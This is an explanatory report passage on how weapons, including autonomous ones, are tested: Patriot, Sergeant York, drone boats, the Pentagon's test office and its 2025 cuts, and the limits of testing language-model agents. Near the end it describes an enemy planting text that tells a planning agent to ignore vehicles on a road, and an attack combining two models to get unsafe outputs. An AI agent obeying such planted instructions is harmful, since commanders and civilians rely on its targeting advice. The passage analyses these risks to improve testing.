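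Other faults may have gone undetected because the tests were too small or left out friendly aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the newest interceptor had gone through only four operational tests, involving seven missiles. Two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Such tests mainly measure whether a missile hits its target. Testers needed to include allied aircraft, real or simulated, to find out whether Patriot would avoid firing on them. After the war, DOT&E said that testing a whole battalion required simulators that could present realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". A later DOT&E report found that the Army still needed a second simulator to run a robust test of this kind. It is not publicly known whether any pre-war test had produced a false track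 like the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

#### What followed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force no longer let Patriot units fire without its specific approval, and the units launched no more missiles in that war. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

It also developed a software upgrade to correct many of the problems. Hawley reports that when a unit tried the upgrade in an operational test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Even so, the request to release the software to units mostly did not address the problems with operators and training. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

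Hawley had warned the Army himself, so he is not a neutral witness. The accident reports and the board's full report are secret, so outsiders cannot check his account against them. But the board independently reached a similar view of the operators' role. The Patriot case is therefore fairly strong evidence that finding a fault is not enough, both before people died and afterwards.

### The Sergeant York gun

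The Sergeant York was an armoured vehicle with two radar-directed, computer-controlled guns, meant to protect American tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had a crew of three and was not an autonomous weapon, but it is one of the few cases in which bad test results clearly ended a weapon already in production.

The Army wanted the gun quickly, so it planned to start production before most of the realistic tests. A test begun in November 1981 showed that the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, had not corrected known deficiencies as required, according to GAO testimony from 1984. The Army still decided to begin production the following May. It then abandoned a seven-month reliability test because the prototype was not fit for testing. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) attributes the Army's persistence partly to the contract, which offered fixed prices if the Army placed its orders by set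 dates, and partly to secrecy, since only a few officials could follow the gun's development. The Army's data sheets also omitted some of the tests' limitations, according to a GAO summary.

In 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back further production until the Army had tested the gun under more realistic conditions. Those tests cost $54 million, according to Time. By the time the results came in, the gun was in its fourth year of production.

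#### A gun that met most of its specifications

In a developmental test that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested, or 87 per cent. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. The subsystem that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures, while the contract required 260. The gun also failed to identify certain incoming objects correctly, but the details are secret.

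An operational test completed in June put the gun in simulated battles. The Army had decided in advance to count the gun as effective if it reduced friendly losses to air attack by 27 to 36 per cent compared with the older Vulcan gun. After 51 valid 30-minute trials, four groups of evaluators drew different conclusions.

| Evaluators | Approach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Gave most weight to more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
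| Army operational test agency | Compared losses, after dropping trials in which the aircraft posed no threat | Effective by the agreed measure, but out of service too often |
| Office of the secretary of the Army | Assessed the results of the trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
| Operational test office | Reviewed the same data | Ineffective, unsuitable for combat, and only a marginal improvement |

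The Pentagon objected to describing the Army's work as three separate verdicts, and said that the last evaluators had more and better data than the first. Even so, the case shows that a small test leaves a lot of room for judgement. Army evaluators worried that 51 trials were too few, and dropping some of them afterwards reduced the sample further.

The reliability results were harder to dispute. The gun was supposed to be available 90 per cent of the time, but was available 64 per cent of the time at best. The Army's test agency estimated that the figure would have been 33 per cent if it had included time spent waiting for parts and other support.

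Weinberger accepted the operational test office's view and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. GAO counts 64 guns delivered out of a planned 614, while press reports gave 65. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion of the programme's projected $4.8 billion, so the tests may have saved up to $3 billion.

Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Even if that had been entirely true, it would not have answered the main objection, which was that enemy helicopters could hover beyond the gun's range and fire at the troops it was protecting. The gun had largely passed verification but failed validation. Comparing its range with that of a Soviet missile also did not require a battlefield test. Weinberger suggested that the gun might have been flawed from the start.

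The cancellation probably prevented harm, because soldiers would have relied on a weapon that could not protect them. Nobody can say how much, since the war the Army wanted the gun for never took place. The case also provides little evidence about unintended engagements, because officials rejected the gun for destroying too few enemy aircraft and breaking down too often, failings that an army has its own reasons to care about.

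### A targeting model that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, carried in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep*, 2021). The program had been trained on data from one sensor, which looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", by Simpson's account, but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent.

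This is a clear example of distribution shift. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is more than the "subtle tweak" the article describes. The test therefore cannot show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. Armies often have plenty of pictures from satellites and drones but few from other viewpoints.

In a weapon, the false confidence would matter more than the low accuracy. If the example munition's model behaved like this over new terrain, three-quarters of the objects it scored at 0.90 might not be tanks, and the munition would still attack them. Counting uncertain scores would not reveal the problem, so analysts would need ground truth.

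The test found the fault while the program was still experimental, as developmental tests are meant to do. But the only public evidence is remarks by one official, Simpson, who did not say how many images the testers used, exactly what counted as a right answer, or whether anyone retrained the program and tested it again. The public record therefore does not show whether anyone corrected the fault. The figure is also five years old, so it does not show how accurate current models are.

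### Marines who hid from a robot

DARPA's Squad X programme developed AI and robots to help infantry squads notice people approaching them. When DARPA (2019) reported on a field test with Marines in California, the programme's manager, Phil Root, spoke of demonstrating autonomy in a way no other nation had. Root later told Paul Scharre about a less flattering trial, which Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds*. Whether that trial was part of the California test is unclear.

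Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells how a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the system so engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged eight Marines to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

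Six days of data collection had not revealed this weakness because nobody had tried to hide. It was exposed in one day when the Marines tried to win. They needed no knowledge of the software, whereas the attackers of the Go program KataGo had to train their own program against it. An army that could not afford an elaborate red team could at least run a trial like this.

The result is imprecise because there were only eight attempts. Even if they had been independent, a system that detected 31 per cent of such attempts would have had a 5 per cent chance of missing all eight. They were not independent, since some Marines used the same trick together. Scharre said in 2023 that the trial did not reflect what AI could do by then.

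The robot's only kind of mistake was failing to detect people. That could get a squad killed, but it would not by itself cause an attack on a civilian. To test for unintended engagements, testers would need to reverse the game and offer a prize for making a bus or an ambulance look like a target.

### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025, the US Navy held a trial off California to show off its leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it from the side and jumped over its deck. The Reuters reporter David Jeans, who obtained videos of the collision, also describes an accident in a separate test a few weeks earlier. A support boat was towing an autonomous boat when the autonomous boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical care.

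An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. If so, tests of single components would tend to miss this kind of interaction fault. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the public has no official explanation.

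The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the trials, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The pause looks like a response to the results, although the unit did not confirm this. The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which made one of the boats in the collision and was producing dozens a month. As with the Sergeant York, the faults came to light after large orders. In April, the Navy office that buys the boats had publicised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels, but that success was evidently poor evidence of how later trials would go.

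Both accidents involved the boats' movement and provide no evidence about how such boats would select targets. The trials also endangered people. Still, losing control of a boat near a rescue crew is better than doing so in a crowded strait, provided that someone finds the cause before the Navy relies on the fleet.

### Faults that testers found and the Navy fixed

The best public example of harm avoided comes from ships' defences against missiles. These defences have to react within seconds, but testers cannot fire missiles at close range towards a crewed ship. The Navy therefore uses an uncrewed ship that carries the real radars and weapons and defends itself. DOT&E (2015) reports that these tests revealed critical problems in the combat systems of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships, that other tests would not have found these problems, and that the Navy had since corrected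 many of them.

The manufacturer's own tests of one of these systems, the Ship Self-Defense System, had already revealed problems. Nobody gave these problems high priority until an operational test showed that they could cause the ship to miss incoming cruise missiles. The realistic test was valuable because it showed officials what a known fault would mean in battle. A similar test might have helped with Patriot if commanders had seen it shoot down a simulated Tornado.

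DOT&E made the claim while arguing that the Navy needed an uncrewed ship to test a new destroyer, so it had a reason to stress the benefits. It also inferred that harm was avoided, since nobody knows whether an enemy would have attacked those ships. But DOT&E named the systems, the method and the response, which most claims of this kind do not.

DOT&E says that from 2009 onwards it published more than 20 early reports on weapons that the military rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the problems it identified were either fixed before deployment or made known to commanders. A commander who knows about a fault can work around it, but the fault remains, and the Patriot case shows how easily such knowledge fails to reach the crews.

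### How often do operational tests find problems?

Individual cases cannot show how often tests work. For several years, the operational test office, DOT&E, counted the problems its tests found. DOT&E says it did this because Congress was concerned that operational tests kept finding problems that developers should have found or fixed earlier. The office called a problem significant if it would lower the office's assessment of whether a system was effective, suitable for use or able to survive attack.

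DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* for fiscal 2014 covers 48 programmes. The fiscal 2015 edition covers 75 tests, some of them on the same programme.

| Result of the operational test | Fiscal 2014 (programmes) | Fiscal 2015 (tests) |
|---|---|---|
| No significant problem | 15 (31%) | 27 (36%) |
| Only problems that people already knew about | 15 (31%) | 19 (25%) |
| At least one new problem | 18 (38%) | 29 (39%) |

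Even after years of developmental tests, nearly four in ten operational tests or programmes revealed a new and serious problem. In a 2015 test, crews had to switch a helicopter's missile-warning and jamming equipment off and on again to clear faults. The manual correctly gave the time for each step, but only a realistic mission showed that the steps together could leave the crew at risk for a long time.

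The 2014 figures include 42 known problems and 27 new ones, and the known ones are more worrying. Of nine programmes whose known problems with effectiveness reappeared in later operational tests, five had not identified a fix before the test began. Some programmes planned to fix such problems in a later upgrade, which can be reasonable, but it means that they entered the test expecting to do badly. As with Patriot, though on a smaller scale, finding a fault was often easier than getting someone to repair it.

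These counts cover systems as different as submarines and payroll software, and most of the problems would never have endangered a bystander. They also date from before the military began to use trained models widely. They are good evidence that realistic tests reveal problems that earlier tests miss, but we can learn little from them about how well tests work for autonomous weapons.

### What share of failures do tests catch?

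No public study seems to have measured what share of dangerous failures tests catch before weapons enter service. That share can't be calculated from counts of problems, because they include only the faults that testers found. A test that finds 12 faults may have caught 12 out of 13 or 12 out of 100.

The 2014 figures allow a rough estimate of the share of problems found before operational tests. Those tests found 69 significant problems, of which 42, or 61 per cent, were already known. The office judged that 11 of the 27 new problems could not have been found earlier. Leaving those out, earlier work had caught 42 of 58, or 72 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because problems that developers had already found and fixed did not appear in the operational tests.

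Making the same calculation for operational tests would require a list of the failures that occurred in war. To find out whether a test had revealed each failure, analysts would need reliable evidence of what happened on the battlefield and access to old test reports. Investigators had both for Patriot, but they may have neither for a munition that destroys itself on enemy territory.

Testers could get a partial answer by having two teams look for faults separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in the example munition's software and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it is equally good at finding all faults, its 15 are half of the total:

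total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimated total is too low if both teams overlook the same things, as they might if neither thought of cardboard boxes. The method also counts all faults equally, although one of the remaining five might cause the munition to hit a bus.

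### Why the public record may mislead

A fault that developers fix before anyone is hurt rarely makes the news, while an accident often does, so tests can look less effective than they are. Suppose 100 weapons each have one dangerous fault. Tests reveal 80 of the faults, but officials ignore 10 of those and developers fix only 70, so 30 weapons enter service with their faults. If 15 of them cause accidents that become public, and armies publicise only two of the repairs, the public will know of 17 cases. Tests will seem to have failed in 88 per cent of them, though they led to repairs in 70 of the 100 weapons.

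Secrecy can also distort the record in the opposite direction, making testing look more successful than it is. With the same weapons and tests, if the accidents happen where nobody can establish the cause, perhaps only one becomes public. If the test office publishes 10 repairs as evidence of its value, the record will contain 11 cases, 10 of them successes.

The real cases show both effects. Patriot shot down allied aircraft with known crews, so several official bodies investigated and some of their findings became public. If an autonomous weapon destroyed an unmarked lorry behind enemy lines, there might be no investigation. The account of the repairs to ships' defences comes from the office that ran the tests. The Marines' trial is well known largely because it is funny, and a trial in which the robot detected everyone probably would not have appeared in a book.

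The record also depends on what governments choose to release. Even the American counts of problems leave out some secret programmes, and there is little comparable information from China, Russia or Israel. The lack of public cases in those countries is no evidence of how well their tests work.

The repository of failures and near misses that the Senate committee proposed in 2026 could reduce this bias, but only if it also recorded faults that testers found and developers fixed. Each entry would need to include when someone first noticed the fault, who received the report, and what they did about it. Analysts could then at least distinguish undetected faults from ignored ones.

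## Who does the testing, and how independent are they?

The people who test a weapon often work for an organisation that wants it to pass. In the United States, manufacturers, programme offices, the armed services' test agencies and the Pentagon's operational test office share the testing, and only the operational test office has no stake in delivering the weapon.

### Testers and their incentives

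A weapon's manufacturer tests it first and knows the most about it, but earns money only if the military buys it. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to advertise flattering figures, such as the example munition's 99 per cent precision when tested on its developers' own pictures.

The programme office, the military team that manages a weapon's contract, budget and schedule, oversees most developmental tests. A bad result can delay or end the project the office exists to deliver. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, warns that programme managers and manufacturers may not tell officials whether they tested a weapon properly.

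Service test agencies, which run operational tests with ordinary troops, are separate from the programme offices but belong to the service that wants the weapon. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, argues that military testers answer to commanders who gain from quick fielding and may hope for industry jobs after they retire. He describes a general incentive and does not show that it distorted any particular test. LaPlante worries instead that the Air Force's test centre may find a fault but lack the influence to get it fixed.

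The operational test office mostly reviews tests that the services run. It approves their plans, checks how they carry them out, and sends its own evaluation to the secretary of defense and Congress. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans that year. It rejected one plan and one broader test strategy because they lacked the resources to validate their simulations. It could reject a plan for the example munition on the same grounds if the army meant to rely on an unvalidated simulator. The office also reviewed completed tests of 26 systems and judged the testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four.

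CNN reports that the office cannot stop a programme, so its influence depends on whether others act on what it writes. Its independence is also limited because the secretary of defense controls its staff and proposes its budget.

### Why Congress created the office

Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. Legislators were worried that soldiers and Marines had died in Vietnam with jammed M16 rifles, which the military had issued despite known problems with jamming and ammunition. They were also worried about the Sergeant York gun, whose program the office helped end in 1985, and the Bradley armoured vehicle. The Army did not fully work out how to test the Bradley until late in its development, and the vehicle then missed its requirements for weight, crossing water and carrying soldiers. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live fire tests, after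 Army officials allegedly misled legislators about the Bradley, according to Defense News.

The office has had opponents ever since. Responsible Statecraft describes two failed proposals, a fiscal 1996 bill to abolish the office and a draft fiscal 2015 provision directing it not to "unnecessarily impede" schedules or raise costs.

### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also gave contracting officers seven days to end the office's contractor support. Published totals for staff and programmes differ because they count different things.

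| Figures | What they count |
|---|---|
| 126, then 30, then 45 | Authorised civilian posts in May 2025, June 2025 and January 2026 |
| 106 | Civilian posts that someone filled at the time of the order |
| 94, then 46 | Civilian and military staff in post before the order, and the number allowed after it |
| 100 to 200 | Contractor staff before the order |
| 265, then 173 | Programmes on the oversight list in fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, for operational tests, live fire tests or both |
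| 251, then 152 | Programmes listed for operational tests in May and August 2025, leaving out those listed only for live fire |

The figures for authorised posts and the larger programme totals come from GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and press reports about it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives the 106 filled posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, only 82 of them civilians, and neither outlet explains the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 46 by adding one senior executive to the memorandum's 45, and its contractor number is an estimate. The cut was therefore about half of the people in post, or three-quarters of the authorised civilian posts.

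*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that the totals of 251 and 152 programmes cover operational tests. These totals imply that 99 programmes were removed, but a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) gives the number as 94 in one place and 99 in another.

The shorter oversight list makes the loss of oversight look larger than it was. GAO found that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, though the office dropped others because it no longer considered oversight necessary. But staff numbers fell by a larger proportion than the list, so the office went from about two programmes for each authorised civilian post to nearly four.

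Some teams regained more of their posts than others. The cyber team went from ten posts to five and was back up to nine by January 2026. The land warfare team, which would probably oversee an army weapon like the example munition, had gone from 19 posts to 4 and then 5. Military Times (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, along with deputy director posts roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. The deputy directors' replacements are more junior and may find it harder to press a service to fix a fault.

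Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data, had stopped.

### Weapons on the fast track

The *middle tier of acquisition* is a route for fielding equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual procurement steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more programmes using this route. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110.

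The law requires the office to oversee major programmes, but for most fast-track programmes the office can choose whether to do so. GAO reports that some of the office's staff fear the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live fire tests, but it does not report that this has happened. The 110 programmes cover many kinds of equipment, so the figures do not show how many autonomous weapons lack independent oversight.

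If the army bought the example munition this way, Directive 3000.09 would still require tests. But the army could plan the tests, run them and judge the results itself unless the office chose to add the munition to its list. The Senate committee's draft law would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as anticipated, a large new task for a much smaller staff.

### Vacancies in the office for responsible AI

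The Pentagon's chief AI office has a division that promotes responsible AI use, partly through tests and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's October 2026 finding that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI.

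Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous tests. These two aims can conflict. If a test showed that the example munition was unsafe over farmland, rigorous testing would require the division to report it, but the report would slow adoption. In August 2025 the department also moved the whole AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, to the under secretary for research and engineering, so the office now has less direct access to the department's leaders.

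### The case for speed

Hegseth argues in his memorandum that the operational test office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Some of the testing does overlap, since manufacturers, programme offices and services all test before the office gives its view. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden and earlier the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but is "burdensome", and that scaling it back "might make some sense" because its scope had grown. The office wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. One well-recorded flight of the example munition could then serve all three, and testers could find problems while they were still cheap to fix. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

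The memorandum projects savings of more than $300 million a year. That is most of the office's budget but only about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the administration proposed for defence in 2027. Cancelling a single programme, the Sergeant York, saved up to $3 billion, or ten years of the projected savings before adjusting for inflation. In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking the department for the analysis behind the estimate.

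The strongest reason for speed is that soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon. In November 2025 Hegseth said that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Suppose the example munition would save five soldiers a month, and further tests would take four months. Let q be the chance that those tests lead developers to fix a fault that would otherwise kill H people. Waiting saves more lives than it costs if

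q × H > 4 × 5

If the fault would kill 60 people, the tests are worth the wait only if q is above one in three. An army may therefore be right to field a weapon it has already tested thoroughly, but it should probably wait if it has barely tested the weapon. This calculation leaves out the option of fielding the munition over open desert while tests over farmland continue. Reviewers also don't have to delay anything if they can study the data as it arrives.

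American bases have reported a surge in unauthorised drone flights, some apparently in coordinated swarms. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that, under a memorandum of 28 September, officials must treat any delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. The memorandum also made a counter-drone task force the repository for technical data and hazard assessments, so that separate units need not repeat the same safety review. It calls for approving software in days or weeks instead of months, but only for "tested, validated systems", so it does not abolish testing.

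A corrected version, issued on 5 November, requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This sensibly exposes the risks of waiting, which reviewers can otherwise ignore. But it also gives them a reason to approve, because each refusal is now reported to people whose job is to remove delays. Requiring officials to record the known risks of each approval as well would balance the incentive. Supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed drone attacks are exempt from senior review, so they depend heavily on these ordinary checks.

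### Faults that nobody records

Staff at the operational test office told GAO that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Commanders cannot work around a fault that nobody has written down, and investigators cannot later establish who should have known about it. Hawley could trace the warnings about Patriot because he had about 20 years of test reports to read.

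The audit identifies a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. The share of tests the office judged adequate in fiscal year 2025 was similar to that of the previous nine years, but this doesn't settle whether the cuts did harm, because they came almost eight months into the year.

Independent evaluation still seems to find many problems. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness the office could judge, it rated four effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. The sample is small, and the mix of systems changes from year to year. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, early fielding and early tests had produced too little data for a full judgement. Speed can therefore leave faults undocumented even when the office has enough staff.

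### The removal of public reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. The office's counts of problems found in 2014 and 2015 came from these reports. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg, the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now officially need a military access card, which requires a background check.

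The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This is plausible, since AI systems can read thousands of pages and connect a radar's weakness in one year with a delayed repair in another. But removing the old reports does little to prevent it, because they had been public for years and a foreign intelligence service could already have copies. POGO also found that many of the files still opened on 17 August for anyone who had the direct address, and it republished them. The security argument is stronger for future reports, but an official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those would be public.

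In a letter of 12 August, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited a law that requires the testing office to give Congress an unclassified version whenever its report is classified or controlled. POGO cites another law that requires the department to post such reports to Congress on a public website.

The office had taken its annual report offline once before, after 2001. Thomas Christie, its director from 2001 to 2005, later favoured putting the reports back online. He told the Center for Public Integrity that the law already allowed a secret version for sensitive details and a public one for the rest.

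### What could outsiders verify?

When test results are secret, outsiders can still count staff, read budgets and investigate individual strikes, but they cannot learn how often the example munition mistakes a bus for a tank, or whether anyone tested it with buses present. Several arrangements could give them more information.

#### Reports to legislators

Congressional oversight already exists, and it has the most force of these options because legislators can read secret results and refuse to pay for a weapon. But the Pentagon controls much of what they see. Congress ordered the operational test office to report within 60 days on how the cuts affected its work, but the office still had not reported by May 2026. In July the Pentagon also blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter.

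Congress could add fast-track programmes to the office's legal duties and give the office its own store of test data. GAO has suggested that Congress consider both changes. Congress could also require a digital fingerprint of each test report on the day officials approve a weapon. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it would change if anyone altered even one number in the report. If the weapon later hit a bus, an inquiry could check whether anyone had changed the report since approval, but not whether the testers had reported their results honestly.

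#### Independent laboratories

A laboratory with access to secret data could test each version of the munition's model on pictures that the manufacturer has never seen. It could then keep the pictures secret and tell the public only whether the model met a stated limit, such as flagging at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000. If the model raised no false alarms on about 3,000 varied pictures of civilian vehicles, that would support the claim at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Even a result as brief as "failed over farmland" can still help an enemy by showing where to hide tanks.

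Such a laboratory would need secure funding. The Institute for Defense Analyses provided outside expertise, but Hegseth's order ended that support within days. A defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office and for contracts with such research centres. The administration has nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027.

#### Exchanges between states

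Governments can share methods more easily than results. The operational test office runs an international programme that lets partner countries use one another's test ranges and resources. Partners could also agree on how to keep test images separate from training images, or how many live flights should accompany a simulation, without revealing any weapon's weaknesses.

Rivals could exchange the same advice, and better tests on either side would lower the risk of an accidental attack. But a state that knows a good testing method doesn't have to use it. Little is publicly known about who checks the testers in China, Russia or Israel. Even if one of these states let foreign inspectors watch a trial, the inspectors would have to confirm that the munitions in its depots ran the same software, and its engineers could replace that software after the inspectors left.

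## Do these methods work for AI agents built on language models?

The example munition's model only scores pictures. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces more text. Developers can turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that gives it a goal, a list of tools and any notes saved from earlier work. The model writes a request, such as "get the latest drone picture of the north road". The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Testers therefore have to judge a long chain of steps as well as the answer.

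### Where an agent could enter the chain

Before launching a weapon, an army has to decide where to point its sensors, combine their reports, identify likely targets, choose a weapon and enter its instructions. Suppose a brigade gives this work to a planning agent, which proposes search rectangles for the example munition. The agent only advises if an officer studies the evidence and draws the final rectangle, but it controls a weapon if it sends the rectangle to the munition and launches it. If an officer merely presses "confirm", the agent's role falls between advising and controlling.

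In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to build AI agents that would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

Bad advice from a planning agent can also lead to an unintended engagement. If the agent overlooks reports of refugees and proposes a rectangular target area that includes their road, the munition may perform exactly as it did in testing and still hit a bus. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fall under Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons but not the planning software around them. If an agent picks out 40 tanks, an officer approves the list within a minute, and guided missiles strike them, the missiles would probably count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, even though software did most of the selecting.

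### The gap in the test manual

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so its binding procedures do not cover language models. The directive still requires tests of any weapon that contains a language model.

Later public guidance does not seem to have filled the gap. For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They concluded that these practices could not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. Secret programmes may have better methods, and the standard test methods that the White House memorandum ordered could eventually cover agents.

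### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions that established test methods rely on and argue that agents weaken all of them. They illustrate each with an imagined command scenario.

#### Specifying the system

Testers cannot try every possible behaviour, so they sort behaviours into classes and test a few from each. In one scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two rear areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester might class both as "reassign a unit" and test only the first, but the second would leave the attacking force exposed.

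Testers also assume that they can specify a system's *inputs*. But an agent that maintains a map of ships chooses which radars and aircraft to query, and it may choose differently when testers change the weather, so they cannot easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources caused an error. Text that an agent retrieves can also act as an instruction. If an enemy planted a message telling AI systems to disregard vehicles on the north road, the planning agent might obey, and checking the message's format would not reveal the problem.

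Tests of how a system works with others are designed for a fixed list of approved connections. That list is out of date as soon as an ally's system joins a coalition network with its own rules of engagement.

#### Stability

Repeated trials are most informative when each is an independent sample of the same behaviour, which testers call *repeatability*. Two headquarters could give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, because each step depends on the one before and small differences grow. If the agent took 20 steps and had an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would finish without a mistake 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, so testers have to run whole missions rather than rely on the success rate of single steps.

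Testers expect their results to stay valid until somebody changes the system, but an agent with a memory can change without a software update. On a ship, for example, it might pass its own guesses to each new watch officer along with real observations. After some months, its memory would contain much that was not there during the tests, but current practice would not call for a retest because the software version would be the same.

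Tests also measure a system against a fixed objective. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may change their priorities because new intelligence justifies the change or because the agent has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the resulting orders can look identical.

#### Combining parts

Engineers usually test components first and then focus on how they interact, assuming that each component will behave much as it did alone. A planning agent might have three other agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan could be sound on its own, but the three might rely on different positions and timetables for the same troops, and nobody would see the fault until the plans were combined.

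Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone. This shows that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe on its own. The 43 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often cooperating agents would go wrong, because the attacker was deliberately exploiting the combination.

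#### Supervision

Test methods often treat the operator as a safeguard, which assumes that the operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it. An agent that continually reassigns units sets the pace, so officers have the least time to check its proposals when the fighting is heaviest. If officers approve 99 per cent of the proposals, this may be because the agent is very good or because they have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues want armies to record each rejection and the reason for it. Testers could also insert a few bad proposals and count how many the officers catch.

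#### How strong is the argument?

Richard and colleagues inferred their conclusions from what agents are like and what test methods require. They ran no operational tests, and most of the literature they used predates military agents. They give good reasons to expect ordinary tests to give misleading results, but they don't estimate how often or by how much.

Designers can also make some of the assumptions hold again. An army could erase an agent's memory after each mission, fix its list of tools, and make agents exchange structured forms instead of free text. These limits would make the agents less useful. For example, an agent without a memory cannot keep a map up to date from one watch to the next.

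### What testers could still show

Richard and colleagues think that narrower claims are recoverable for specification, stability and combination, if the methods for testing them mature. They do not assess supervision, which requires experiments with human subjects and a stable baseline to compare against. For the planning agent, the narrower claims might be:

- Bounded mission: the agent proposes rectangles only in one desert sector, in daylight.
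- Correct steps: it consults current traffic reports before every proposal, as its logs confirm.
- Enforced limits: a separate program blocks any rectangle within two kilometres of a main road.
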